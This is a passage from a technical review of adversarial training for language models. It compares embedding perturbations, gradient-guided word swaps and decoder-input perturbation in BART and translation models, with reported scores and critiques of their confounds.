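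A shared limit also has a drawback, because the average shift per token shrinks as the text gets longer. An AdvGrad perturbation spread evenly over 400 tokens moves each token by 0.01, compared with 0.04 when spread over 25 tokens.

In *TAVAT*, Li and Qiu (2020) argue that a single limit on the perturbation for the whole sequence is too crude, because some words matter much more to a task than others. They scale each token's perturbation separately, allowing larger ones for tokens with larger gradients, and then project the whole sequence's perturbation onto a shared radius. They also keep a table with a perturbation for every token in the vocabulary, so a word starts from its perturbation in earlier sentences instead of random noise.

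On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, their method raised the score of BERT, a pretrained encoder without a decoder, from 78.3 to 80.9, compared with 79.4 for FreeLB. The two methods differ in both their limits and their starting points, so the comparison does not show how much the token-level limits contribute. The result also comes from a model that classifies text rather than generating it.

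The effect of a given radius also depends on the size of the embeddings, so a model could make any fixed perturbation harmless by learning very large ones. Miyato and colleagues prevented this in their film-review classifiers by rescaling the embeddings to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and found that a radius of 5 worked well. With 256 numbers per word and an average review of 239 words, that is about 2% of the norm of the review's concatenated embeddings. Zhu and colleagues did not rescale the embeddings during training, but when they tested robustness, they set the radius for each input to 1% of the norm of its embeddings.

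### Which layer to perturb and how many steps to take

The embeddings are only the first set of vectors inside BART. Its encoder and decoder have 12 layers each, and each layer produces a new vector for every token. Wu and colleagues tested perturbations at every second layer, from the embeddings (layer 0) to the final output (layer 12). They moved the perturbation in either the encoder or the decoder and kept the other one at the embeddings.

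On XSum, ROUGE-L rose as the perturbation moved to higher layers, peaked at layer 8 in both the encoder and the decoder, and then fell. It dropped sharply when Wu and colleagues perturbed the decoder's final output. They explain that a perturbation there affects only the last operation, which turns the vectors into word probabilities. No earlier layer has to learn to withstand it. The peak at layer 8 is less certain, since it comes from one score on one dataset. Vectors can also differ in size from layer to layer, so a radius of 0.2 may be a stronger perturbation at some layers than at others.

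Work on pretrained encoders suggests one reason why the embeddings may not be the best place to add perturbations. In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023; not the AdvSeq group) fine-tuned BERT with ordinary embedding perturbations and measured how far these moved the encoder's output, the vectors on which a small classifier bases its answer. On HellaSwag, a common-sense reasoning test, the perturbations raised the loss more than random noise did but moved the encoder's output no further. They misled the classifier while barely affecting the encoder, and training against them lowered accuracy from 39.4% to 36.0%.

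Their alternative, CreAT, also perturbs the embeddings, but it searches for a perturbation that both raises the loss and turns the encoder's output away from its original direction. CreAT raised accuracy to 40.5%. Perturbing a middle layer of BART may help for a similar reason, but nobody has shown this for an encoder-decoder model.

The number of steps is a separate choice. Taking a single step relies on the loss being roughly linear over the whole radius. Several smaller steps, each using a new gradient, can follow a curved loss. To test how reliable such a search is, Zhu and colleagues ran 2,000 steps from each of 100 random starts on fine-tuned RoBERTa, another pretrained encoder, and reached almost the same loss every time. A long search therefore seems to find the worst case for text as well as for images, at least within a small radius, but we can infer little from this about a one-step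 search.

Wu and colleagues compared one perturbation step with two on BART's decoder. The second step improved ROUGE-L when they perturbed layers 0, 2 or 4. At layers 6, 8 and 10, it made no difference or lowered the score. They use one step in AdvGrad because they found it was effective and took less computation.

The oversized random start may partly explain why a second step helps at the embeddings. For a 25-token summary, the start has a length of about 0.92. After one step and projection to a length of 0.2, the gradient component is only about 0.08. A second step in the same direction would raise it to about 0.19, because the first projection has already shrunk the noise. But the same should be true at higher layers, so this cannot explain why the second step did not help there.

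Dropout complicates the search further because it switches off a random set of units on each training pass, so each gradient comes from a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues kept the same units switched off throughout each search, which raised RoBERTa's score on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, from 69.31 to 71.12. Dropout can also affect a single KL-based step. If the clean and perturbed passes switch off different units, their predictions differ even with no perturbation, and part of the gradient reflects that difference.

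### When a shifted embedding matches no text

The main objection to AdvGrad is that most shifted embeddings don't match any real word. AdvGrad moves every embedding slightly, unlike a word swap, which moves a few embeddings a long way.

In Miyato and colleagues' film-review classifiers, a rescaled word embedding has 256 numbers and a typical length of 16, so two unrelated words are about 23 apart. The perturbation has a radius of 5, which is less than a quarter of that distance even if all of it were applied to a single word. Close synonyms may be nearer to each other, but in practice the perturbation is spread over hundreds of words.

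Zhu and colleagues reply that their attack is "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can change embeddings in ways that no edit can. This would be true if the attack had no size limit. Within a small radius, however, it cannot reach most of the embeddings that a word swap would produce, so neither attack is strictly stronger.

Automatic word swaps can change a text's meaning, as they did in the attacks on BART. Adding a tiny vector to an embedding seems less likely to turn one fact into another, so Wu and colleagues treat AdvGrad's samples as preserving meaning. But human raters cannot check this assumption as they can check a word swap, because a perturbed embedding has no text to read.

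The objection matters less if the perturbations serve only as regularisation, as Miyato and colleagues intended. But Wu and colleagues also present AdvSeq as a way to make BART robust to word changes.

Tests on pretrained classifiers suggest that little of the robustness gained by shifting embeddings carries over to real edits to text. AdvGLUE is a version of several GLUE tasks with altered words, altered sentences and examples written by people to mislead models. In the CreAT experiments, Wu and colleagues report that BERT averaged 35.4% accuracy on AdvGLUE with standard fine-tuning and 37.6% with FreeLB. FreeLB raised accuracy by 5.3 points on judging whether a sentence answers a question, but lowered it by 0.7 points on film reviews.

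Zhao and Mao (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness*, attribute such results to the gap between embeddings and tokens. Their method adds the gradient to the embeddings and passes them to a second language model, which fills in masked positions with real words. For example, it can turn "I like this funny movie" into "I enjoy this funny film". They report 80.1% on AdvGLUE, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier training method they compared it with.

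That 34-point difference overstates the benefit of using real words. Zhao and Mao took the earlier results from other papers, while their own method starts from DeBERTa-v3-large, a strong pretrained encoder. The CreAT paper reports 59.1% for an earlier version of DeBERTa-large without adversarial training, though on a different part of the benchmark. Zhao and Mao also train their model to detect which words have changed, which may explain some of the improvement.

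In *AdvAug*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues train translation models on "virtual sentences", which are embeddings sampled from a smooth space between and around real sentence pairs. These embeddings still need not match any text. Wu and colleagues keep AdvGrad's small shifts and also train on real word swaps, choosing the replacements with a gradient from the same backward pass.

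## Building adversarial samples by swapping words

Swapping words takes a harder search than shifting embeddings because a step along the gradient almost never ends on the embedding of a real token. The method instead has to search for a token whose embedding lies in roughly that direction.

### Choosing a replacement with the gradient

Let $e(x_i)$ be the embedding of the word at position $i$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. Replacing the word with a candidate $v$ moves the embedding by $e(v) - e(x_i)$. The usual rule picks the candidate whose displacement makes the smallest angle with the gradient:

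$$x_i' = \underset{v \in V_i}{\arg\max}\; \cos\big(e(v) - e(x_i),\; g_i\big), \qquad \cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $V_i$ is the set of candidates for that position. A cosine of 1 means the displacement points in the direction of the gradient, and a cosine of 0 means the two are perpendicular.

Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) and there are two candidates:

| Displacement | Distance | Cosine with the gradient | First-order rise in loss |
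|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.6 | 3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6 |

The cosine rule picks the first candidate, while a rule based on the dot product, which is the first-order estimate of the rise in loss, would pick the second. The dot product tends to be larger for distant words, where the estimate is least reliable because the gradient only describes the loss close to the original embedding. The cosine does not depend on distance. Displacements of (0.003, 0.004) and (30, 40) also have a cosine of 1, although the smaller would barely change the loss and the larger could lead to an unrelated word.

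### Why the candidates need limits

Neither rule accounts for meaning. When the whole vocabulary is available, the token that best matches the gradient could have almost any meaning. In the unrestricted attack that Michel and colleagues tested, for example, "construisant" ("building") replaced "pourquoi" ("why"). Training on such a pair would teach the model to translate "building" as "why".

Researchers therefore restrict $V_i$ to a short list, either by taking the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space or by masking the word and using a language model to predict which words fit the gap. Neither method reliably preserves meaning. For example, "June" and "April" are close neighbours because they occur in similar sentences, and both fit "born on 10 ___ 1977" equally well.

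A short list also makes the attack weaker. The smaller translation model in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* uses 512-dimensional embeddings and a Chinese vocabulary of 46,000 tokens. If the displacements pointed in random directions, the best of 46,000 candidates would have a cosine of about 0.19 with the gradient, and the best of ten would have about 0.07. For the same distance, a swap from a list of ten would therefore have about a third of the effect of a swap from the whole vocabulary. This estimate is rough because real embeddings aren't random.

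Chen and colleagues observed this trade-off when they attacked fine-tuned summarisers. All the models they tested did worse as the list of candidates grew. They limited the list to ten words, mainly to save time and memory, and removed antonyms and very common words from it.

### AdvGen on the encoder's input

Cheng and colleagues called their 2019 method AdvGen. They used it on translation models trained from scratch, and it changes the source sentence as follows:

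1. Sample a fixed share of the positions at random, with every position equally likely. The share was 25% for Chinese–English.
2. At each sampled position, take the ten words that a bidirectional language model considers most probable given the words on both sides. Remove the original word if it is among them.
3. Compute the gradient of the translation loss with respect to the original word's embedding.
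4. Replace the word with the candidate that has the highest cosine.

The language model speeds up the search, since comparing all 46,000 tokens at every position would be very slow. Cheng and colleagues also expect it to keep the new words close in meaning to the old ones. They trained it on the source side of the same translation data and kept updating it alongside the translation model.

AdvGen makes all the swaps in parallel, using gradients from the unchanged sentence, so it ignores how the swaps interact. Two swaps that are each harmless may together produce nonsense, or one may cancel the effect of the other. A search that recomputed the gradient after every swap would avoid this but would need many more passes through the model.

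The altered sentence then becomes a new training example with the original translation as its target. AdvGen also swaps words in the decoder's input, and most of its benefit comes from those swaps. On the Chinese–English validation set, standard training scored 44.59 BLEU. Training the language models alongside the translation model, without any swaps, raised this to 45.08, possibly because the models share their embeddings. Source swaps added only another 0.15 points. They helped more when AdvGen also altered the decoder's input, raising the score from 46.26 to 46.95.

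Swapping more words did not help when the decoder's input was left unchanged. Replacing 25% of source words gave 45.23 BLEU, but replacing 50% gave 44.25 and 75% gave 44.18, both worse than standard training. One possible explanation is that heavily altered sentences no longer match their translations, although they may also just be too garbled to learn from.

### AdvSwap on fine-tuned BART

AdvSwap is the word-swapping half of AdvSeq, which Wu and colleagues used to fine-tune pretrained BART. It differs from AdvGen mainly in where it makes the swaps. AdvGen picks positions at random, while AdvSwap looks for the input tokens that matter most to the output:

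- For summarisation and dialogue, it ranks the input tokens by the length of their gradients and takes the top 15%.
- For table-to-text generation, it samples two short spans from the reference and takes the input tokens that also occur in them. If a span contains "Landscape painting", AdvSwap changes those words in the table.

Wu and colleagues use word overlap for tables because a biography mostly copies its facts from the table, so the overlap shows directly which input produced which output. XSum summaries are usually too loosely worded for this.

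AdvSwap then replaces each chosen token using the cosine rule. The gradient comes from the same backward pass as AdvGrad's, but it is taken at the original embeddings, which also affect the likelihood part of the loss. It therefore points partly towards making the reference less probable, whereas AdvGrad's gradient points only towards changing the predictions. AdvSwap does not use a language model. Wu and colleagues write that they search among neighbours in the embedding space, but they don't specify the neighbourhood's size, and their formula as printed covers every other token in the vocabulary.

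Their published samples suggest that the swaps usually stay close:

| Original | After AdvSwap |
|---|---|
| Landscape painting | Land Painting |
| New South Wales | New South Welsh |
| Kevin Wheatley | Kevin wheatleys |
| the County Londonderry school | The Londond school |
| struck by a girl holding a wand | strike girls holding a Wand |
| not likely to behave in an inappropriate way | not likely behaves InAn Way |

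Wu and colleagues conclude that the swaps add diversity and preserve the original meaning. Many do preserve it, but by changing capital letters and word endings instead of substituting synonyms, so the samples look more like typing errors than paraphrases. Some swaps also lose information. They remove Londonderry as the school's location, and the last sentence hardly makes sense without "inappropriate".

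### Where the swaps should go

Wu and colleagues tested several ways of choosing which tokens to swap. In the table below, the rows without swaps show results for AdvGrad alone, taken from their main experiments, and the other rows show results for the full AdvSeq. Overlap is measured with BLEU for WIKIPERSON and ROUGE-L for XSum. Support from the source is measured with PARENT for WIKIPERSON and FactCC for XSum.

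| Dataset | Tokens swapped | Overlap | Support from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIKIPERSON | None | 31.17 | 56.81 |
| | Words shared with sampled spans | 30.37 | 57.33 |
| | Largest gradients for sampled spans | 29.68 | 56.84 |
| | Words shared with the whole reference | 31.43 | 56.59 |
| XSum | None | 37.81 | 23.49 |
| | Largest gradients for the whole reference | 37.69 | 24.67 |
| | Largest gradients for sampled spans | 37.56 | 24.24 |
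| | Words shared with the whole reference | 37.37 | 24.17 |

The second XSum row in the paper's ablation lists 37.81 instead of 37.69. This is probably a copying error, because the main results list 37.69 for AdvSeq and 37.81 for AdvGrad.

On WIKIPERSON, whether swapping helps depends on which tokens are swapped. Swapping words shared with sampled spans raised PARENT by about half a point over AdvGrad alone. Choosing words by gradient ranking gave no gain, and matching against the whole reference lowered the score. Wu and colleagues explain that matching against the whole reference selects every value in the table. The model then has to write a biography from a table in which every fact may have changed.

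The order is different under BLEU, where the whole reference scores highest. Wu and colleagues trust PARENT more because some WIKIPERSON references contain claims that the table doesn't support, and a model can raise its BLEU score by generating similar unsupported claims.

On XSum, none of the swapping strategies improved ROUGE-L over AdvGrad alone. FactCC rose by up to 1.2 points, but it is a noisy score, and differences this small could be due to chance.

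All these comparisons vary only where AdvSwap replaces words, so they can't show whether using the gradient to choose the new word gives better replacements than choosing at random from the same neighbours.

### Interpolating between altered sentences

AdvGen's sentences are often unnatural, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledged a year later when they introduced AdvAug, also for translation models trained from scratch. AdvAug runs AdvGen twice on the same sentence pair and mixes the embeddings of the two altered versions, $x'$ and $x''$, position by position:

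$$e(\tilde{x}_i) = \lambda\, e(x_i') + (1 - \lambda)\, e(x_i'')$$

The weight $\lambda$ is random, but it stayed close to one half in the best setting. AdvAug mixes the two decoder inputs in the same way. It uses the probabilities the model predicts for the unaltered pair as the target, which worked better than using the reference.

Mixing the two versions makes the swaps milder. When each version changes 25% of the source words, both change a given word about 6% of the time, and exactly one changes it about 38% of the time. Most altered positions therefore hold a roughly even blend of the original word and a substitute, so the original is still partly present even if the substitute has the wrong meaning.

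Training with AdvAug's loss on these mixed sentences gave 47.89 BLEU on the Chinese–English validation set, compared with 46.95 for AdvGen. Training on two altered versions without mixing them gave no gain over AdvGen, so the extra data alone do not explain the improvement. Some of the gain may come from the new target, or from a training schedule that concentrates on difficult examples. Adding mixtures of unrelated sentence pairs raised the score to 49.26.

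### Learning to make the swaps

AdvGen computes a new gradient for every sentence and discards it afterwards. Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant (2021), in *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a second network to propose the swaps instead. This generator is a masked language model that reads the source and target sentences together. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{generator}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{mlm}} - \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}}$$

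The first term rewards words that fit the context, and the second rewards words that make the translation model fail. They set $\gamma$ to 1. Picking a single token would normally block the gradient between the two networks, so they use Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to random sampling that lets the gradient pass. They train both networks from scratch at the same time.

Their experiments include two controls that they say earlier papers had left out. Training on altered copies doubles the number of sentences in each update, so they tested standard training with double the batch size. They also tested random replacement. These are the scores on unaltered English–German text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens:

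| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.1 |
| Standard, double batch size | 26.7 |
| Random replacement | 26.4 |
| Learned generator | 26.8 |
| Learned generator, $\gamma = 0$ | 26.9 |

Doubling the batch size accounted for almost all of the gain. The generator did no worse without its adversarial term, though the term made translations more stable when the input changed. Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant also failed to reproduce AdvGen's published English–German results, even after discussing the code with its author. But on a much smaller German–English dataset, their version of AdvGen scored 34.9, compared with 34.0 for random replacement and 33.5 for standard training. The gradient may help when data are scarce, but AdvGen's changes to the decoder's input could also explain the difference.

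### Swapping whole phrases

Replacing one word at a time can break a fixed expression. *PAEG* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "a cooked hot dog in a bun". "Warm" is a reasonable substitute for "hot", but "a cooked warm dog" no longer refers to the same food. Their method replaces the whole phrase, for instance with "sausage rolls".

The method starts from the positions with the largest gradients. BERT, the pretrained encoder, generates ten candidate words for each position, so a two-word phrase has 100 possible combinations. A phrase dictionary then removes the combinations that aren't real phrases. To apply the cosine rule to a phrase, Wan and colleagues average the embeddings of its words and, separately, their gradients.

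The translation models were not pretrained, although BERT was. On Chinese–English, the average score was 41.09 BLEU with standard training, 41.96 with single-word swaps from BERT's candidates, and 43.24 with phrase swaps. Wan and colleagues attribute the 1.28-point gain over single-word swaps to the use of phrases. However, their description suggests that the single-word version picked randomly among BERT's candidates, in which case the gain would also include the effect of the gradient used in the phrase version. AdvGen, which swaps single words and uses the gradient, scored 42.60 in the same experiments. By that comparison, phrases add about 0.6 points.

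### Using a second model to protect the meaning

Another way to preserve meaning is to use a model that translates in the opposite direction. In *Doubly-Trained Adversarial Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, Tan, Ding and colleagues (2021) pair a Chinese–English model with an English–Chinese one that uses the same Chinese embeddings. They freeze everything else and adjust those embeddings to make the first model worse while keeping the second good. After 20 passes through the data, the Chinese–English model fell from 22.8 BLEU to 0.3, but the English–Chinese model fell only from 36.0 to 33.5. They take this as evidence that the adjusted embeddings still carry the meaning of the Chinese words.

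The next step turns the adjusted embeddings back into words. Each token has a 24% chance of being replaced by the token whose original embedding is most similar to its adjusted one, and a 6% chance of being deleted. The Chinese–English model then trains on the altered sentences. Tan and colleagues call their models pretrained because they had already trained them on translations, but neither model had BART's pretraining on unlabelled text.

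The adjusted embeddings are the same for every sentence, so each token always has the same replacement, even when a word has two senses. AdvGen's language model would usually avoid this. When 30% of the tokens in test sentences were replaced, the best version lost 12% of its BLEU score, compared with 15% for a model trained on ordinary nearest-neighbour swaps.

### When a swap makes the target wrong

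All of these methods change the input but keep the original target, which is either the tokens that the model must predict or the model's own predictions for the original input. If a swap changes a fact, the model is trained to ignore the change. For example, the article about the Tockwith crash says that there were "no injuries", and a language model could easily propose "several" for "no". With the original summary as its target, BART would learn to write that nobody was hurt when the article reports several injuries.

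Some of the papers' own examples swap words in ways that change the correct translation. Cheng and colleagues present changing "he" to "she" as a minor edit to a Chinese sentence meaning "he is a handicapped person". The model's output, "one of her handicapped people", is clearly wrong, but the original translation is also wrong once the subject is a woman. Wan and colleagues describe changing "Cezanne loved drawing apples" to "eating apples". They also change the German verb in the decoder's input from "malt" ("draws") to "isst" ("eats") but keep the original target, so the model is trained to translate a sentence about eating apples into one about drawing them.

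Even a low error rate per swap adds up in a long document. Swapping 15% of the tokens in a 400-token article means 60 swaps. If only 2% of them changed a fact, about 70% of articles would contain at least one changed fact. Many of those facts would not appear in the summary, but AdvSwap picks the tokens with the most influence on it. For tables, it picks the names and values that the biography copies.

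AdvSeq made a worrying error in a test on an altered table with the birth date 17 June 1844. It wrote "17 Jane 1844", while standard fine-tuned BART copied the date correctly. Training on near-misspellings may have caused the error, though a single example can't show that it did. Such training teaches a model to treat similar-looking tokens as interchangeable.

The right output for a swapped input is sometimes unclear. When Chen and colleagues changed "wildfire" to "bonfire", their own model, trained partly on swapped inputs, still wrote "wildfire", and they count this as a success. Hundreds of homes were under evacuation orders, so the writer almost certainly meant "wildfire". But restoring the expected word would be harmful if the unexpected one were correct.

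Chen and colleagues filter out some errors by excluding names and antonyms, but neither rule prevents "government" from being replaced with "party". They also describe no protection for numbers.

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, let the meaning of the source change and update the target to match. In their example, a swap turns the Chinese word for "huge" into the word for "light", so the old translation no longer fits. Their method replaces a phrase in the source and masks the matching phrase in the translation. A second language model uses the new source sentence to fill the gap, in this case with "light". The pair is valid again if the new phrase is a correct translation.

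Without a fixed reference, they test whether a swap has fooled the model by translating the altered sentence into the target language and back, then comparing the result with the altered sentence. If the round trip gives a BLEU of 50 for the original sentence and 20 for the altered one, the relative decrease is 60%. The model that translates back could have caused the decrease, so they also run a round trip that starts from the target side. They keep the pair only if the first decrease is large and the second is small.

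The method depends on automatic word alignment and on the language model's translation of the new phrase, and a mistake in either creates a wrong target. It also suits translation better than summarisation, where a word in the article may match nothing in the summary or affect all of it. Table-to-text generation would be easier, because the reference biography repeats many of the table's values word for word. For example, changing Adam Darski's band from Behemoth to Dream in both the table and the reference would give a correct training pair.

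## Perturbing the decoder's input

Adversarial training can also alter the decoder's input, the tokens written so far. Suppose a reference summary begins "A light aircraft has crashed into a field". To learn to predict "crashed", the decoder normally reads "A light aircraft has". A word swap might change this to "A light helicopter has", while an embedding perturbation would keep the words and add a small vector to each word's embedding. The correct next word is still "crashed" in both cases.

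If $x'$ is the altered source text and $z'$ the altered decoder input, the likelihood loss becomes

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid z'_{\le t},\, x')$$

Because the decoder input begins with a start symbol, the model uses $z'$ up to position $t$ to predict $y_t$. It still learns to output "aircraft" after "A light", and "helicopter" appears only in the input for predicting later words.

Replacing a word with one that changes the meaning does less harm in the decoder's input than in the source article, where it can make the original target false. If the wrong word is in the decoder's input, the article still contains the right fact, and the model learns to follow the article.

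### Exposure bias

The main argument for perturbing the decoder's input is exposure bias. Under teacher forcing, the decoder receives only reference text during training, but at inference it receives its own output, including any mistakes. BART's pretraining does not remove this mismatch, because it corrupts only the encoder's input and gives the decoder the original text. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), teacher forcing remains the most popular approach in both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, partly because the model can process every position at once.

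*Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation* (Korakakis and Vlachos, 2021) estimated the damage by giving translation models the correct earlier tokens at test time. Its Transformers, trained from scratch, improved from 34.08 to 35.96 BLEU on German–English and from 27.13 to 29.14 on Vietnamese–English. These gains probably overstate the damage, because the correct tokens also reveal the reference's wording, and even a model that never made mistakes would score higher with them.

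The harm seems to be greatest on unfamiliar text. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German–English models from scratch on medical texts. On other medical texts, 1–2% of the translations were fluent but unrelated to the source, compared with 33–35% on legal texts, IT manuals, the Koran and film subtitles. For example, one model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it."

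Wang and Sennrich then compared the probabilities that a model gave to correct translations of the unfamiliar texts and to random medical sentences. After the first few words, the two were about equal. These probabilities therefore do little to correct a model that has started on the wrong sentence.

They also continued training with a method that samples whole translations from the model and makes the better ones more probable, so the model learns from its own prefixes. On unfamiliar texts, this reduced the share of translations unrelated to the source from 33% to 26% and raised BLEU from 11.2 to 12.0. On medical texts, BLEU barely changed, from 58.9 to 58.8. Reducing exposure bias can therefore help on unfamiliar texts without improving scores on ordinary test data.

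Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters for text. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) finds that it considerably affects models that generate audio tokens, but cites evidence that accumulated errors may matter little for text.

### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling addresses exposure bias directly, by mixing the model's own predictions into the decoder input. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, flip a weighted coin for every position. The decoder reads the correct token with probability $a$, and otherwise a token sampled from the model. An untrained model's samples are nearly random, so $a$ starts close to 1 and falls during training. One of their schedules is

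$$a = \frac{k}{k + e^{i/k}}$$

where $i$ is the number of training steps so far. With $k = 1000$, the probability reaches one half after about 6,900 steps.

Bengio and colleagues tested scheduled sampling on image captions with a recurrent text generator trained from scratch. It raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6, but a model always given its own samples as input scored only 11.2. Replacing tokens with random words gave 29.2, so most of the BLEU gain depended on using the model's own words. On CIDEr, another caption score, random words gave about half of the gain. In a parsing experiment, Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from less overfitting or from a smaller mismatch between training and use.

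Keeping the original target causes a problem when the sampled word changes the sentence's structure. Suppose the reference begins "A light aircraft has crashed" and the model samples "crashed" in place of "has". The decoder then reads "A light aircraft crashed", but its next target is still "crashed". Many such examples could train the decoder to ignore the word it has just generated.

Korakakis and Vlachos tested this by measuring how much source and prefix tokens contributed to each prediction. Scheduled sampling did make models rely more on the source and less on the prefix. They consider this useful in translation, since the prefix may be wrong but the source does not change. It also had a large cost when the prefix was right, as their German–English scores show:

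| Training (Transformer, not pretrained) | Decoder reads its own tokens | Decoder reads the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.08 | 35.96 |
| Scheduled sampling | 34.65 | 29.84 |

Korakakis and Vlachos applied scheduled sampling after standard training, so they describe this loss as forgetting. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for correct prefixes raised the first score further, to 35.19.

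*Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues, 2019) made scheduled sampling faster by predicting all the replacement tokens at once. The paper also tested the method on summarisation with models trained from scratch. The smaller model gained 2.50 ROUGE-L points when it took the most probable token at each step, but only 0.34 with beam search, which keeps several partial summaries and can drop one that starts badly. This fits the exposure-bias explanation, since the gain was larger where a mistake was harder to undo. The larger model gained 0.44 points without beam search and lost 0.74 with it.

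A later variant, *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2021), uses more predicted tokens towards the end of the sentence. But more exposure to errors is not always better. *S²LMR* (2026) trains a model to retrieve passages in several steps, and keeps teacher forcing because performance with predicted prefixes fell faster as the context grew.

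### How AdvGen alters the decoder input

AdvGen, the word-swapping method for translation models trained from scratch, alters the source sentence and then the decoder input. Cheng and colleagues call the source swaps an attack and the decoder swaps a defence. They expect altered source words to cause translation errors, which the decoder then has to read as input.

**Positions.** AdvGen favours output words linked to the changed source words. The link is the attention weight $M_{ij}$ between source word $i$ and output word $j$. If $C$ is the set of changed source positions, the probability of choosing output position $j$ is

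$$P(j) = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} M_{ij}}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in C} M_{ik}}$$

Suppose a translation has three words, whose attention weights on the changed source words add up to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Their probabilities of being selected for change are then 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. In the best Chinese–English setting, AdvGen changes half of the output positions, so it also changes many words that have only low attention weights on the changed source words.

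**Candidates.** For each chosen position, AdvGen scores possible replacements with an equal mix of two models:

$$Q(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, P_{\text{language model}}(w \mid \text{words on both sides}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, P_{\text{translation}}(w \mid \text{earlier words},\, x')$$

The language model gives high probability to words that fit the sentence, and the translation model to words that fit the source. In "A light ___ has crashed", the language model might give "car" a probability of 0.3 and "plane" 0.2. If the source is about an aircraft, the translation model might give "car" 0.01 and "plane" 0.5. The mixture then gives "car" 0.155 and "plane" 0.35. Because the translation model's input is the altered source, its candidates can include mistakes that the source swaps make likely.

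AdvGen uses the gradient to choose replacements from the ten best candidates, as it does in the source. For the decoder's input, the gradient comes from the loss on the altered source, so the decoder swaps depend on the source swaps.

Like scheduled sampling, AdvGen uses the translation model's suggestions, but it chooses the most damaging candidate instead of sampling a likely one. Its language model also uses the words that follow, which makes repetitions such as "crashed crashed" less likely.

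### Encoder, decoder or both

Four groups compared perturbations on each side. All the scores below are for unaltered test inputs, and only BART was pretrained.

| Method and model | Score | None | Encoder only | Decoder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGen word swaps, Chinese–English (Cheng and colleagues) | BLEU | 44.59 | 45.23 | 46.26 | 46.95 |
| AdvGrad embedding shifts, pretrained BART on XSum (Wu and colleagues) | ROUGE-L | 36.88 | 37.47 | 37.70 | 37.81 |
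| Embedding shifts, English–German Transformer (Sato and colleagues) | BLEU | 29.15 | 29.95 | 29.62 | 30.13 |
| Embedding shifts, English–German recurrent network (Sato and colleagues) | BLEU | 27.73 | 29.03 | 27.49 | 29.47 |
| Random words, smaller English–German Transformer (Takase and Kiyono) | BLEU | 26.59 | 26.38 | 26.61 | 26.48 |
| Random words, larger English–German Transformer (Takase and Kiyono) | BLEU | 26.88 | 27.27 | 26.89 | 27.57 |

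Perturbing both sides was best in five of the six rows. There is no consistent winner between encoder and decoder.

The strongest evidence for perturbing the decoder's input comes from AdvGen. Compared with training its language models without any swaps, swapping words in the decoder's input adds 1.18 BLEU points, swapping words in the source adds only 0.15, and doing both adds 1.87. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, but the comparison is confounded because the decoder-only version has no changed source words to guide its choice of positions and picks them at random. The scores also come from the validation set that Cheng and colleagues used to tune their settings.

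The share of words replaced in the decoder input had little effect on BLEU. With an unaltered source, replacing 25%, 50% or 75% of the words gave 46.19, 46.26 and 46.14 BLEU. When three out of four words are wrong, the decoder has to rely on the source rather than learn to recover from an occasional mistake. Korakakis and Vlachos measured the same shift towards the source under scheduled sampling.

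For pretrained BART, the gains from perturbing the encoder and the decoder overlap a great deal. Perturbing only the decoder raised ROUGE-L by 0.82 points and perturbing only the encoder raised it by 0.59, while perturbing both raised it by 0.93. The three versions rank in the same order on QuestEval, but FactCC is highest when only the encoder is perturbed, at 24.56, compared with 23.85 for the decoder and 23.49 for both. FactCC is noisy, so this may not mean much, but the best version for overlap with the reference may not be the best for faithfulness.

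Sato and colleagues, by contrast, found that perturbing the encoder worked better than perturbing the decoder for both types of model. Perturbing only the decoder of their recurrent network gave slightly worse results than standard training. These scores are averages over five trained models, so they are less likely to reflect one lucky run.

Takase and Kiyono's results depend on model size. Replacing words in the decoder input with random ones made almost no difference to either model. Doing the same in the encoder input lowered the smaller model's score and raised the larger one's, and the larger model did best with both inputs perturbed. They conclude that a model needs enough parameters to benefit from perturbing both inputs. However, the pattern for the smaller model is weak. When they blanked out words instead of replacing them, the smaller model did best with the encoder input perturbed,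 and none of its scores differed from standard training by more than 0.3 points.

The choice of replacement words may explain why decoder swaps helped so much more in AdvGen. On the same Chinese–English data, Cheng and colleagues also tested SwitchOut, which replaces words in both the source and target sentences with random ones. It scored 45.47, compared with 46.95 for AdvGen. Part of that difference comes from AdvGen's language models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using gradients to choose words.

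### Robustness or repair of exposure bias

Higher scores on unaltered inputs are not enough to explain why decoder perturbations help. The decoder may have learned to cope with its own mistakes, the whole model may have become more robust to changes in the source, or the perturbations may simply reduce overfitting.

One could separate these explanations by scoring each model on clean and altered sources, first with the decoder reading its own tokens and then with it reading the reference:

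- Repair of exposure bias should help when the decoder reads its own tokens, but not when it reads the reference.
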